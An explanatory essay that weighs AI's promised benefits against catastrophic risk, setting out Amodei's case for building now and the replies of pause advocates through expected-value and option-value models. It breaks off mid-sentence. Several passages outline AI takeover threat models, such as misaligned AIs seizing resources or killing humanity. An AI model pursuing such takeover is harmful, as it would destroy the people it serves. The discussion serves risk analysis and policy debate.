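# How pause advocates answer the argument that AI's benefits justify building it now

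## The argument from benefits and the people who reject it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems often defend the work by what it could bring: cures, longer lives, faster science. Activists and researchers who want the work to stop, for a time or for good, reply that these benefits do not justify building the systems now. Much of the dispute centres on Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. Anthropic is the main example of a safety-focused lab, a company that builds frontier AI while saying that reducing AI's risks is central to its purpose. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

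Both sides think the danger is real but disagree about how to respond. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged that AI poses a risk of human extinction comparable to pandemics or nuclear war (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). Extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible catastrophe, one after which no later choice can restore what was lost. A permanent loss of human control over AI would be another. Most of the critics want a pause, meaning a halt to developing more powerful general AI until developers meet stated safety conditions, while existing systems stay in use. A coordinated pause binds all leading developers at once, usually through a treaty or law. Unilateral restraint means that one lab slows or stops while its rivals carry on.

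### What Amodei expects from powerful AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worked in biology before moving to AI, gives the fullest statement of the hoped-for benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult codebases. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

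Amodei avoids the word "superintelligence", which he called meaningless in a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). His critics use it for AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The AI he describes, millions of fast copies of a scientist better than a Nobel laureate, would at least come close to that, so the two camps are arguing about much the same kind of AI.

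AI this capable may arrive soon. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), repeats the definition and says that such AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. This algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

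Amodei argues that such a system would speed up medicine, though some limits on research would remain even if intelligence were plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, good data are scarce, and trials on people take years. But he claims that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people several times over, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

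From this he infers that a large supply of talent, working on many problems in parallel, could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. That would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments can't begin until others have produced results. He considers clinical trials a smaller obstacle than they may seem, arguing that much of their slowness comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators move faster when a treatment works well, he argues, as when they approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

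The argument is weakest where it infers future discoveries from past ones. CRISPR was a great tool that went unnoticed for decades, but we can't tell from one example how many others remain to be found. A list of successes also leaves out the problems that very clever people spent their careers on without success. Amodei concedes that he has no rigorous method for his forecasts and that they will almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

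He expects medicine to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. Medicine would also prevent most genetic disease and cure much of the rest. It would prevent Alzheimer's, though it might not repair brains the disease has already damaged. Most mental illness would become curable. The human lifespan would double to about 150 years. He defends this forecast by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but grants that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different task. People might then live long enough for further advances to keep them alive as long as they wished, though he doesn't guarantee that biology allows it.

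### From future cures to building now

The argument for hurrying rests on the harm of delay, meaning the deaths and suffering that earlier AI would have prevented and the gains it would have produced. This is personal for Amodei, whose father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a breakthrough within the next four years turned that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. In the interview, Amodei said the breakthrough came "maybe three or four years" later and raised the cure rate from 50% to roughly 95%, and Fortune (2025) reported the same figures. All three accounts come from one conversation and none names the disease, so the numbers rest on his word.

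Taken at face value, the figures mean that fifty of every hundred patients died under the old treatment and five under the new one. For each year the cure was delayed, 45 of every hundred people with the disease died when they could have lived. Amodei told his interviewer that he wants everyone to have AI's benefits "as soon as possible", and that it angers him when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down. But ordinary medical research found this cure without help from powerful AI. The story shows that people die when a cure comes late, but it doesn't show which technology would have brought this one sooner.

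Amodei has never laid out the case for building as a formal argument. Assembled from his essays and interviews, it runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.
2. So for every year that powerful AI comes later, people die whom it would have saved.
3. If a careful lab holds back, others will build the technology nearly as fast.
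4. A careful lab at the frontier makes a good outcome more likely than it would be without one.
5. Therefore a careful lab should build powerful AI now.

Amodei argues in the 2026 essay that others would build it anyway, and he calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable". He also argues that a careful lab can be a good influence on others through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties a developer's safety measures to the abilities of its models. According to Amodei's account in The Singju Post, this gave people inside rival companies the standing to press for policies of their own.

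Two of these premises are in tension. If rivals would build powerful AI nearly as fast, Anthropic could stop tomorrow and the cures would arrive nearly on time. Delay would do great harm only if everyone stopped, as in a coordinated pause. The lives that AI might save are therefore an argument against a treaty, but a poor one against unilateral restraint. To argue against stopping alone, Anthropic has to rely on the good it does by being at the frontier. Amodei partly grants this in the 2024 essay, where he writes that market forces make many of the benefits look inevitable, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks.

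His conclusion is also conditional. In the 2025 interview he rejected the idea that Anthropic is rolling dice, and described a process with many steps in which each more powerful model brings heavier testing. He said he would call for slowing down a lot if models became a few years more advanced while the techniques for steering them did not improve. A supporter of a pause could accept nearly all of this and disagree with him only about whether it is already time to slow down.

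### What the critics ask for

PauseAI is the most moderate of the main campaigns. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces its name to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has since become PauseAI's largest single funder. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

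PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that every UN member state would sign. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs. Inspectors would track chips, visit data centres and monitor energy use to catch secret training runs. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, without a guarantee that it is safe. "More powerful" means more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or abilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. The leading developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so this treaty would now halt the training of new frontier models.

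The halt would end once developers know how to build such systems safely and the public has democratic control over them. PauseAI's *FAQ* asks for "provably safe AI" and adds that most members consider themselves techno-optimists who found it hard to accept that AI might be an existential risk. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* treats a pause that never ends as a failure, since humanity would lose AI's benefits and might meet other dangers that AI could have helped avert. Yet the treaty proposal allows that nobody may ever solve the safety problem and says the ban should then stand, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of a temporary halt.

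PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Under the code of conduct that PauseAI sets for its protesters, they pledge nonviolence and obedience to the law.

That rule caused a split. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Morgan describes two activists drawn together by a shared belief in direct action, but Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Neither founder is still in the group. Stop AI says it removed both in 2025, while Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes, shortly before his hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. The group has held sit-ins and blocked doors. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of its organisers presented a planned sit-in at OpenAI's gate as a peaceful way to be a thorn in the company's side.

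Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI generally more intelligent than any one person. It also calls on governments to destroy existing models at or above GPT-4's level, so its demands go well beyond a pause as defined above. Its proposal would eventually cap the training of any neural network at 10¹² operations, one ten-trillionth of PauseAI's threshold. Stop AI likens this figure to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson was rated at 80 trillion operations per second, and the cap applies to total operations, so Watson would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would forbid most of the medical AI that PauseAI means to spare. That is probably more than Stop AI intends, since it says it wants to leave room for some specialised tools.

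Stop AI also responds to people who want to build a superintelligence and ask it to cure cancer. The group argues that this makes no sense without proof that the system will stay safe forever, that no experiment could provide such proof, and that nobody should therefore ever build it. This position is consistent, but it would rule out building the system at any risk above zero, however large the benefit.

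Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and they made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), drafted by colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Much of the plan concerns verification, because the parties would not trust one another. People would keep the safe AI applications they already have. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

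The word "premature" in that title matters because Yudkowsky and Soares are not against the future that Amodei describes. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures", in which technology frees people from biological limits such as ageing. Many in PauseAI seem to want something similar, once it is safe, but Stop AI does not.

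Critics of this argument say that the size of the benefits cannot settle the matter without considering the odds of disaster, because a cure is worth nothing to people whom an irreversible catastrophe has already killed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that "now or never" is a false choice, because benefits that come later are still benefits. PauseAI would leave narrow AI alone, and many critics expect much of the hoped-for medical progress to come from such tools. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, objects that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. PauseAI and MIRI answer the claim that rivals would build the technology anyway by proposing a treaty that would bind the rivals too. If one of these answers fails, the others can still hold; for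 example, Aguirre's objection about consent would stand even if narrow AI cured very little.

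## Why benefits count for nothing after an irreversible catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if superintelligence were safe, people would die because of a delay in building it. But they argue on the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". A woman with cancer gains nothing from a system that could have cured her but kills her instead, and that system also kills everyone who was healthy. They therefore think rushing would get humanity "worse than nothing".

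Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a new drug's side effects are local, whereas an AI catastrophe would be global, and "extinction is forever". A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and most patients will still be alive to take a better one. They allowed that AI's benefits could justify the risk if it were negligible, which they suggested would mean less than 0.001% per century.

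Dead people can't benefit from a cure, but a patient who knows this may still be right to choose a dangerous operation. Whether the same fact rules out building superintelligence depends on the odds of catastrophe, the size of the benefit and the alternatives.

### The now-or-never formula

Let W stand for the value of the world as it is, B for the benefit that a safe superintelligence would add, and x for the chance that building it destroys everything. If nobody ever builds it, the world keeps W. If somebody builds it now, the result is W + B with probability 1 − x and nothing with probability x. The expected value of building (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) is therefore (1 − x)(W + B). Building now beats never building when

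(1 − x)(W + B) > W, or equivalently x < B / (W + B).

If superintelligence would double the value of the world, the benefit B equals the world's current value W, and the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 50%. If B is nine times W, the limit is 90%. If B is only a hundredth of W, the limit is just under 1%. The formula already treats benefits as worthless after a catastrophe, because it multiplies x, the probability of catastrophe, by zero. This lowers the expected value of building superintelligence but doesn't rule out every gamble.

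The size of B can be estimated from *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. On Jones's scale, W is 6 and the 55-fold rise makes B only 4, which puts the now-or-never limit at 40%. Jones stops below that limit, at one in three, because by then another year of growth is not worth another year of risk.

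The answer changes sharply if extra consumption loses its value faster. Under another assumption common in economics (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), well-being starts at 6 and can never pass 7, however rich people become, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven, about 14%. In Jones's model, the best policy is then to stop using AI after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. If each year of use carries a 2% chance of extinction, the best policy under either assumption is never to start. Jones says he made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

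Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They find that a planner acting for humanity with realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to build such AI if some danger of extinction will always remain. That conclusion fails only if well-being can rise without limit as people grow richer.

Wealth may therefore justify little risk. Longer lives are an exception, as Jones points out, because they are measured in the same units as the lives a catastrophe would take. If someone with 40 years left could gain another 360, her B is nine times her W. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar calculation to set the limit on acceptable risk at 97%. Amodei's forecasts for medicine thus support the gamble more than any forecast of economic growth does.

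### How much risk is too much

One way to argue against the gamble is to show that x is large. The formula implies that the gamble is worth taking only if B exceeds W multiplied by x / (1 − x). At a 10% risk, B must be more than a ninth of W. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project uses a 75% risk in a worked example of development at full speed. At that risk, B must be more than three times W, and at 99%, more than 99 times W.

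In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the precautionary principle and deny that they are warning of a fringe risk just to be safe. They think superintelligence built on the current path will very probably kill everyone. Their remark about killing the same people depends on that high probability, so someone who puts the risk at 10% can agree that the dead don't benefit and still want to build superintelligence.

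Another way to answer the argument from benefits is to refuse some gambles however large the benefit. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb and colleagues (2014) use "ruin" for losses from which a system cannot recover. They hold that precaution should decide the matter where ruin is possible, while people can weigh other harms against benefits. One of their reasons is that even a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. A 1% risk taken a hundred times leaves about a 37% chance of survival.

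A bet that the economist Tyler Cowen described in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022) shows what can go wrong without such a rule. The bet has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing to, provided that the two Earths did not interact. With B equal to W, a 49% risk is just under the limit, so playing is worthwhile under the formula, and remains so after every win. Ten rounds raise the expected value by about a fifth but leave roughly one chance in 840 that anything still exists, which is a good reason not to trust expected value alone when everything is at stake.

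AI development may resemble a series of such bets more than a single one. Gan distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of running a given model, which grows with every month of use. The AI Futures Project has proposed a risk of 1% a month as an example of a cap for each company. At a steady 1% a month, the risk over an 18-month advance to AI that dominates the best human experts would add up to about 16%.

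An absolute rule against any chance of ruin would forbid every option, though, because a world without superintelligence still faces pandemics and nuclear war. People have to compare the dangers instead. If never building carried a 10% risk of ruin, and B were equal to W, the highest acceptable risk from building now would rise from 50% to 55%. Stop AI demands proof of permanent safety without accounting for this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a less rigid threshold, but the formula doesn't yield it either, because a one-in-100,000 risk would be worth taking for a benefit just over a hundred-thousandth of W. To justify such a low threshold, they have to count a much larger loss, and they do appeal to the cosmic future that extinction would forfeit.

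### Waiting to learn

The formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most critics want it later, if it can be safe. Choosing among launch dates raises further questions about whose interests count, but a simple example shows what a delay could be worth. Suppose that W and B are each 100 and that the system has a 20% chance of being fatal. A test would reveal whether it is fatal, but the delay would reduce B by 10%.

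| Choice | If the system is safe (80%) | If it is fatal (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Build now | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Wait for the test | 190 | 100 | 172 |

Someone who had to choose between building now and never building should build, since the 20% chance that the system is fatal is far below the 50% limit. If waiting is also possible, it is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.8 × 190 + 0.2 × 100 = 172. Compared with building now, waiting loses 10 if the system was safe all along, an expected loss of 8, and gains 100 if it was fatal, an expected gain of 20.

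Waiting has an advantage because only one of the two possible mistakes can be corrected. If people delay a system that would have been safe, they can still build it later, but if they build a fatal one, nobody is left to correct the error. Economists worked out this reasoning for forests and land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that delaying an irreversible step has value. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

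*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) explains the asymmetry with a polluted lake. If a government controls pollution and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the lake changes irreversibly, later controls won't restore it.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calculates it by comparing a decision made after learning the facts with the best decision made without them. In the example, people who could learn without delay whether the system is safe would build a safe one and leave a fatal one unbuilt, for an expected value of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100, or 180. The best they can do without learning is 160, so the information is worth 20, and the delay reduces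 that by 8. Information can't have a negative value here, since people who learn something useless can still do what they would have done anyway. But the delay needed to get it can lose more value than the information adds.

A pause that ends with a good test is also better than the permanent ban Stop AI wants. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, shows that postponing a decision about developing a forest is always better than committing to preserve it forever, as long as some finding would make development worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to AI, and Stop AI can reject it only by claiming, as it does, that no experiment could ever show superintelligence to be safe.

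But in the example, waiting beats building now only if the chance of a fatal system is above one in eleven, about 9%. At 5%, building now is worth 190 and waiting is worth 185.5. The test also has to work. At the example's original odds, if the test never raised false alarms but caught only 40% of fatal systems, waiting would be worth exactly as much as building now. With a worse test, it would be worth less. In the extreme case, the OECD says, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

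Nobody knows how quickly safety research would succeed. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measured data, researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling. That would take at least 17 months if a lab devoted all its computing power to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, but Gan allows only 30 for all of development, assuming that a rival would then take the lead.

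The case for waiting also depends on how society gets the information. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that a society able to learn about a technology's risks over time should adopt it gradually. In their model, society learns as time passes, regardless of how much people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only through use, so slower adoption means slower learning. If people can later withdraw the technology, it may then be best to adopt it quickly, even for a planner who mildly expects it to do more harm than good. Irreversible adoption partly restores the case for caution. Still, Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, finds that the case for waiting can disappear if the only way to get the information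 is to commit irreversibly.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. With a fatal superintelligence, the evidence of danger would come with the catastrophe, too late for anyone to act on it. His argument applies better to the weaker systems built before it. Developers may learn how to handle a dangerous system by building slightly weaker ones, which is close to how Amodei describes Anthropic's approach. Researchers could keep studying existing models during a pause, but they would lose whatever they could learn only from stronger ones. The option-value argument is strong if researchers can learn the crucial lessons from existing models, and much weaker otherwise.

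### If the pause never ends

Waiting keeps AI's benefits available only if people eventually build it. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) estimates a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Some moratoria have been short, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, but Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident grew into a plan to phase out all its plants. Governments could also ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning, or regulate it so heavily that hardly anyone builds it. Barnett cites American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely changed since 1990, as an example of such heavy regulation.

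He expects governments to extend a temporary AI pause by default, because he knows of no method for proving that a new system is safe. They might also fear a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The difficulty of proving safety is a serious problem for PauseAI's demand for "provably safe AI". The test in the example gives a clear answer, but if no system could ever pass it, waiting would mean never building and would be worth 100 instead of 172.

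Suppose instead that the pause has a probability p of being permanent. Waiting is then worth 172 − 72p, which is less than the 160 from building now if p exceeds one in six. Barnett's estimate of 10–50% is for a delay of more than ten years, and he does not find a truly permanent ban particularly plausible. But a delay of many decades would lose more than the 10% of B assumed in the example.

This objection fails when the risk is high. If the chance of a fatal system were 60%, building now would be worth only 80, less than the 100 from never building, so even a permanent pause would be better. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate has good reason to hesitate over a pause that might become permanent. That possibility shouldn't deter Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the risk is high, even though they would also consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created such minds.

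Barnett argues that a very long ban would probably require a world government, since any country that broke it could become enormously rich. A commenter on his essay replied that people and states would almost certainly rather resume AI development than accept totalitarian rule. If so, a ban that needed a world government would probably collapse.

A ban also differs from extinction because living people can repeal it, but repeal would not help those who died while it lasted. Barnett also imagines a stable world regime whose citizens come to see stagnation as natural, until some other disaster kills them. Both a ban and continued development therefore risk irreversible loss. The OECD makes a similar observation about climate policy, where governments can neither recover the money they spend on prevention nor undo the warming they fail to prevent.

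### If something of value survives

The formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero. That may be right for extinction, but some irreversible catastrophes would leave people alive. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and Growiec and Prettner include a future in which survivors can never escape a drastically worse condition. If S is the value that remains after the catastrophe, the limit for building now becomes B / (W + B − S). With W and B at 100, a takeover that left half the value of today's world would raise the limit from 50% to 67%. A dystopia with S at −100, as bad as today's world is good, would lower it to 33%.

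Barnett doubts that AIs indifferent to people would kill everyone. Following the economist Robin Hanson, he suggests that they would mainly want freedom, perhaps including the freedom to own property and choose their work. He asks why they wouldn't try to settle conflicts peacefully, as people often do even when one side is much stronger. A commenter replied that many animals have fared badly as humans thrived, and asked why people should expect to be treated like pet dogs rather than like birds that have lost their habitat. Analogies won't settle this, but the case for waiting doesn't depend on total extinction. In the example above, building now becomes as good as waiting only if a takeover would leave 60% of the present world's value.

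Some people would set S high because they value the AIs themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad?" He thinks it is arrogant to assume humans should be the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a *New York Times* account in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

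Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors and have values unlike their own. They object that a rushed superintelligence may not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. It would more likely seize the resources that any other civilisation would need. In a parable, Soares describes an AI that kills humanity and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. The shows' complexity alone doesn't make them worth anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also regard killing everyone now alive as a grotesque wrong, whatever comes afterwards.

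Their reply depends on a forecast of what a superintelligence built in a hurry would want, and Sutton could reject that forecast. But showing that AI successors would have some worth would not be enough to justify haste. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after people have learned how to create minds that would make a good future. Even someone who cares as much about AI successors as about people has a reason to wait, unless the minds that a race produces would be about as good as those people could create with more care.

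## Whether the benefits can wait when future generations count

In the worked example of waiting for a test, the delay used up a tenth of the benefit. The true loss could be far larger or far smaller, depending mostly on whose interests count. A person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only people who already exist. On that view a long pause loses a great deal, because many of those people will die before it ends. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on present choices. Almost everyone who could benefit from superintelligence has yet to be born, so on this view waiting a few decades loses very little.

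### The cost of delay

In *The costs of caution* (2023), Kelsey Piper gives one of the most forceful accounts of the harm of delay, although she wants AI development to slow down. She was answering a man on Twitter who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill people, who might not live until Christmas.

Piper thought the argument for building AI now deserved a proper answer. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year lose a child under five. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI able to do their work could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of better ones. Piper argued that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI being built.

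At 150,000 deaths a day, each year of delay means at most about 55 million deaths. Slow clinical trials don't by themselves reduce that number. If cures arrive seven years after the AI that finds them, delaying the AI by a year also delays the cures by a year, and a year's worth of patients still miss them. The actual number would be lower because AI may never cure some of what kills people, and ordinary research will cure some of it anyway.

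Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that speeding up advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. She mostly placed her hope in people taking the time to learn how to build such systems safely. In her essay, she measures the harm of waiting in lives lost, but she doesn't say how much safety would justify that loss.

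### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delaying advanced technology in general. His loss is much larger than Piper's because he includes everyone who could live if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, he estimated the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

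Bostrom acknowledged that this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. But an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, would lose all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades, the most that people could realistically cause, would lose only a tiny share of the future.

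Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The number makes sense if the future lasts at least a billion years, since 1% of a billion is 10 million. He advised utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to focus on minimising existential risk and treat speed as secondary.

*Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the phrase in Bostrom's title strictly means the loss from delay, although many writers use it for the loss from extinction. The loss from delay favors faster development, while the loss from extinction favors caution, and Bostrom argues that the loss from extinction is overwhelmingly larger.

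### Half a chance now or a better one later

Liron Shapira applied similar reasoning to AI in *Pausing AI is positive expected value* (2024), a reply to people who accuse PauseAI of leaving out the benefits of good AI. He compared superintelligence by 2034 with superintelligence by 2100, using figures he hoped optimists would accept.

| | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes right | 50% | 70% |
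| Value if it goes right | $10²⁶ | $10²⁶ − $10²⁴ |
| Value if it goes wrong | −$10¹⁸ | −$10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | about $5 × 10²⁵ | about $7 × 10²⁵ |

A future in which AI never surpasses human intelligence is worth zero on this scale. The prize of $10²⁶ is the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths. The loss of $10¹⁸ represents a trillion future lives at a million dollars each, and is too small compared with the prize to affect the result. Shapira deducted $10²⁴, or 1% of the prize, for the 66 years of waiting, in which billions of people would die of cancer and old age.

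If V is the value of success, building by 2034 is worth 0.5V. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.99V, or 0.693V, which is almost 40% more.

The 1% penalty is generous to those who want to build AI now. Shapira values a future person at a million dollars, and at that value five billion deaths during the pause would amount to a loss of $5 × 10¹⁵. His penalty is 200 million times as large.

The same comparison works for any figures. Suppose that building now succeeds with probability p, and that waiting raises the probability to p + Δ but loses a share d of the value. If failure is worth almost nothing next to success, waiting is better when

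(p + Δ)(1 − d)V > pV, or equivalently d < Δ / (p + Δ).

With Shapira's probabilities, the limit on the delay penalty is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, so he could have made the penalty 28 times as large and still reached the same conclusion. He could also have kept the penalty at 1% and assumed a much smaller gain in safety, since about half a percentage point would have been enough to break even.

Shapira thinks the true chance of success by 2034 is well below 50%, which strengthens the case for waiting. If a pause raised the chance from 10% to 30%, it would be worthwhile even if it lost up to two-thirds of the value.

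The rule also works when the risk is low. In *AI pause can be the best course of action* (2024), Lukas Gloor complained that critics assume only a very high risk could justify a pause. Gloor put the risk of ruin at 70%, but argued that a five-year pause would be worthwhile even if it only cut the risk from 5% to 4%. The limit on d is then 0.01 / 0.96, or just over 1%. At Shapira's rate, a five-year pause would lose less than 0.1%, so Gloor is right if the future counts for as much as Shapira assumes.

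### What could overturn the result

The gain of 20 points is an assumption. Shapira tells readers to add 20 points or more to their own probability of success in 2034, reasoning that researchers would use the extra decades to learn how to align AI. But he also says his argument holds for anyone who puts the risk at 5% or above, and for someone at 5%, a pause could add at most five points. At Shapira's 1% penalty, that person should still wait if a pause would add about one point. If a pause would add nothing, any delay is a loss. Whether a pause would lower the risk is a separate dispute that the size of the future can't settle.

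Waiting also helps only if civilisation survives in the meantime. A commenter objected that Shapira had ignored the chance of civilisation collapsing for good without superintelligence. Shapira replied that he expected the world to keep improving until 2100 and doubted that adding other disasters would change his conclusion. They could change it if they were likely enough. If s is the chance that something else destroys civilisation before 2100, waiting is worth 0.693(1 − s)V, which falls below 0.5V once s passes 28%, or about 0.5% a year. Gloor's pause gains only one point, so a smaller risk from other dangers, about 0.2% a year, would cancel the gain.

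This gives supporters of a pause a reason to care about pandemics and nuclear war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that lower risks from other sources might let humanity safely postpone superintelligence. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers the possibility that humanity is passing through a dangerous period that faster discovery would end sooner. If AI would end that period, each year of waiting adds danger. A short pause that brings most of the gain in safety is therefore much easier to defend than one lasting until 2100.

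The 28% limit also covers the chance that the pause never ends, because on Shapira's scale a world without superintelligence is worth almost nothing compared with V. If the only choice were between building at once and never building, then on Shapira's figures, building would be the better choice even if the chance of success were only about one in 100 million. An enormous future therefore supports a temporary pause, but it is a powerful argument against the permanent ban that more radical campaigners such as Stop AI want. However, Shapira notes that the case for pausing or stopping would be stronger if failure could create suffering on an astronomical scale, and a large enough loss of this kind could justify a ban too.

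### The claims of people alive now

Matthew Barnett, who also warned that a pause might never end, has spent several years attacking the impersonal argument. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* he identified four assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion:

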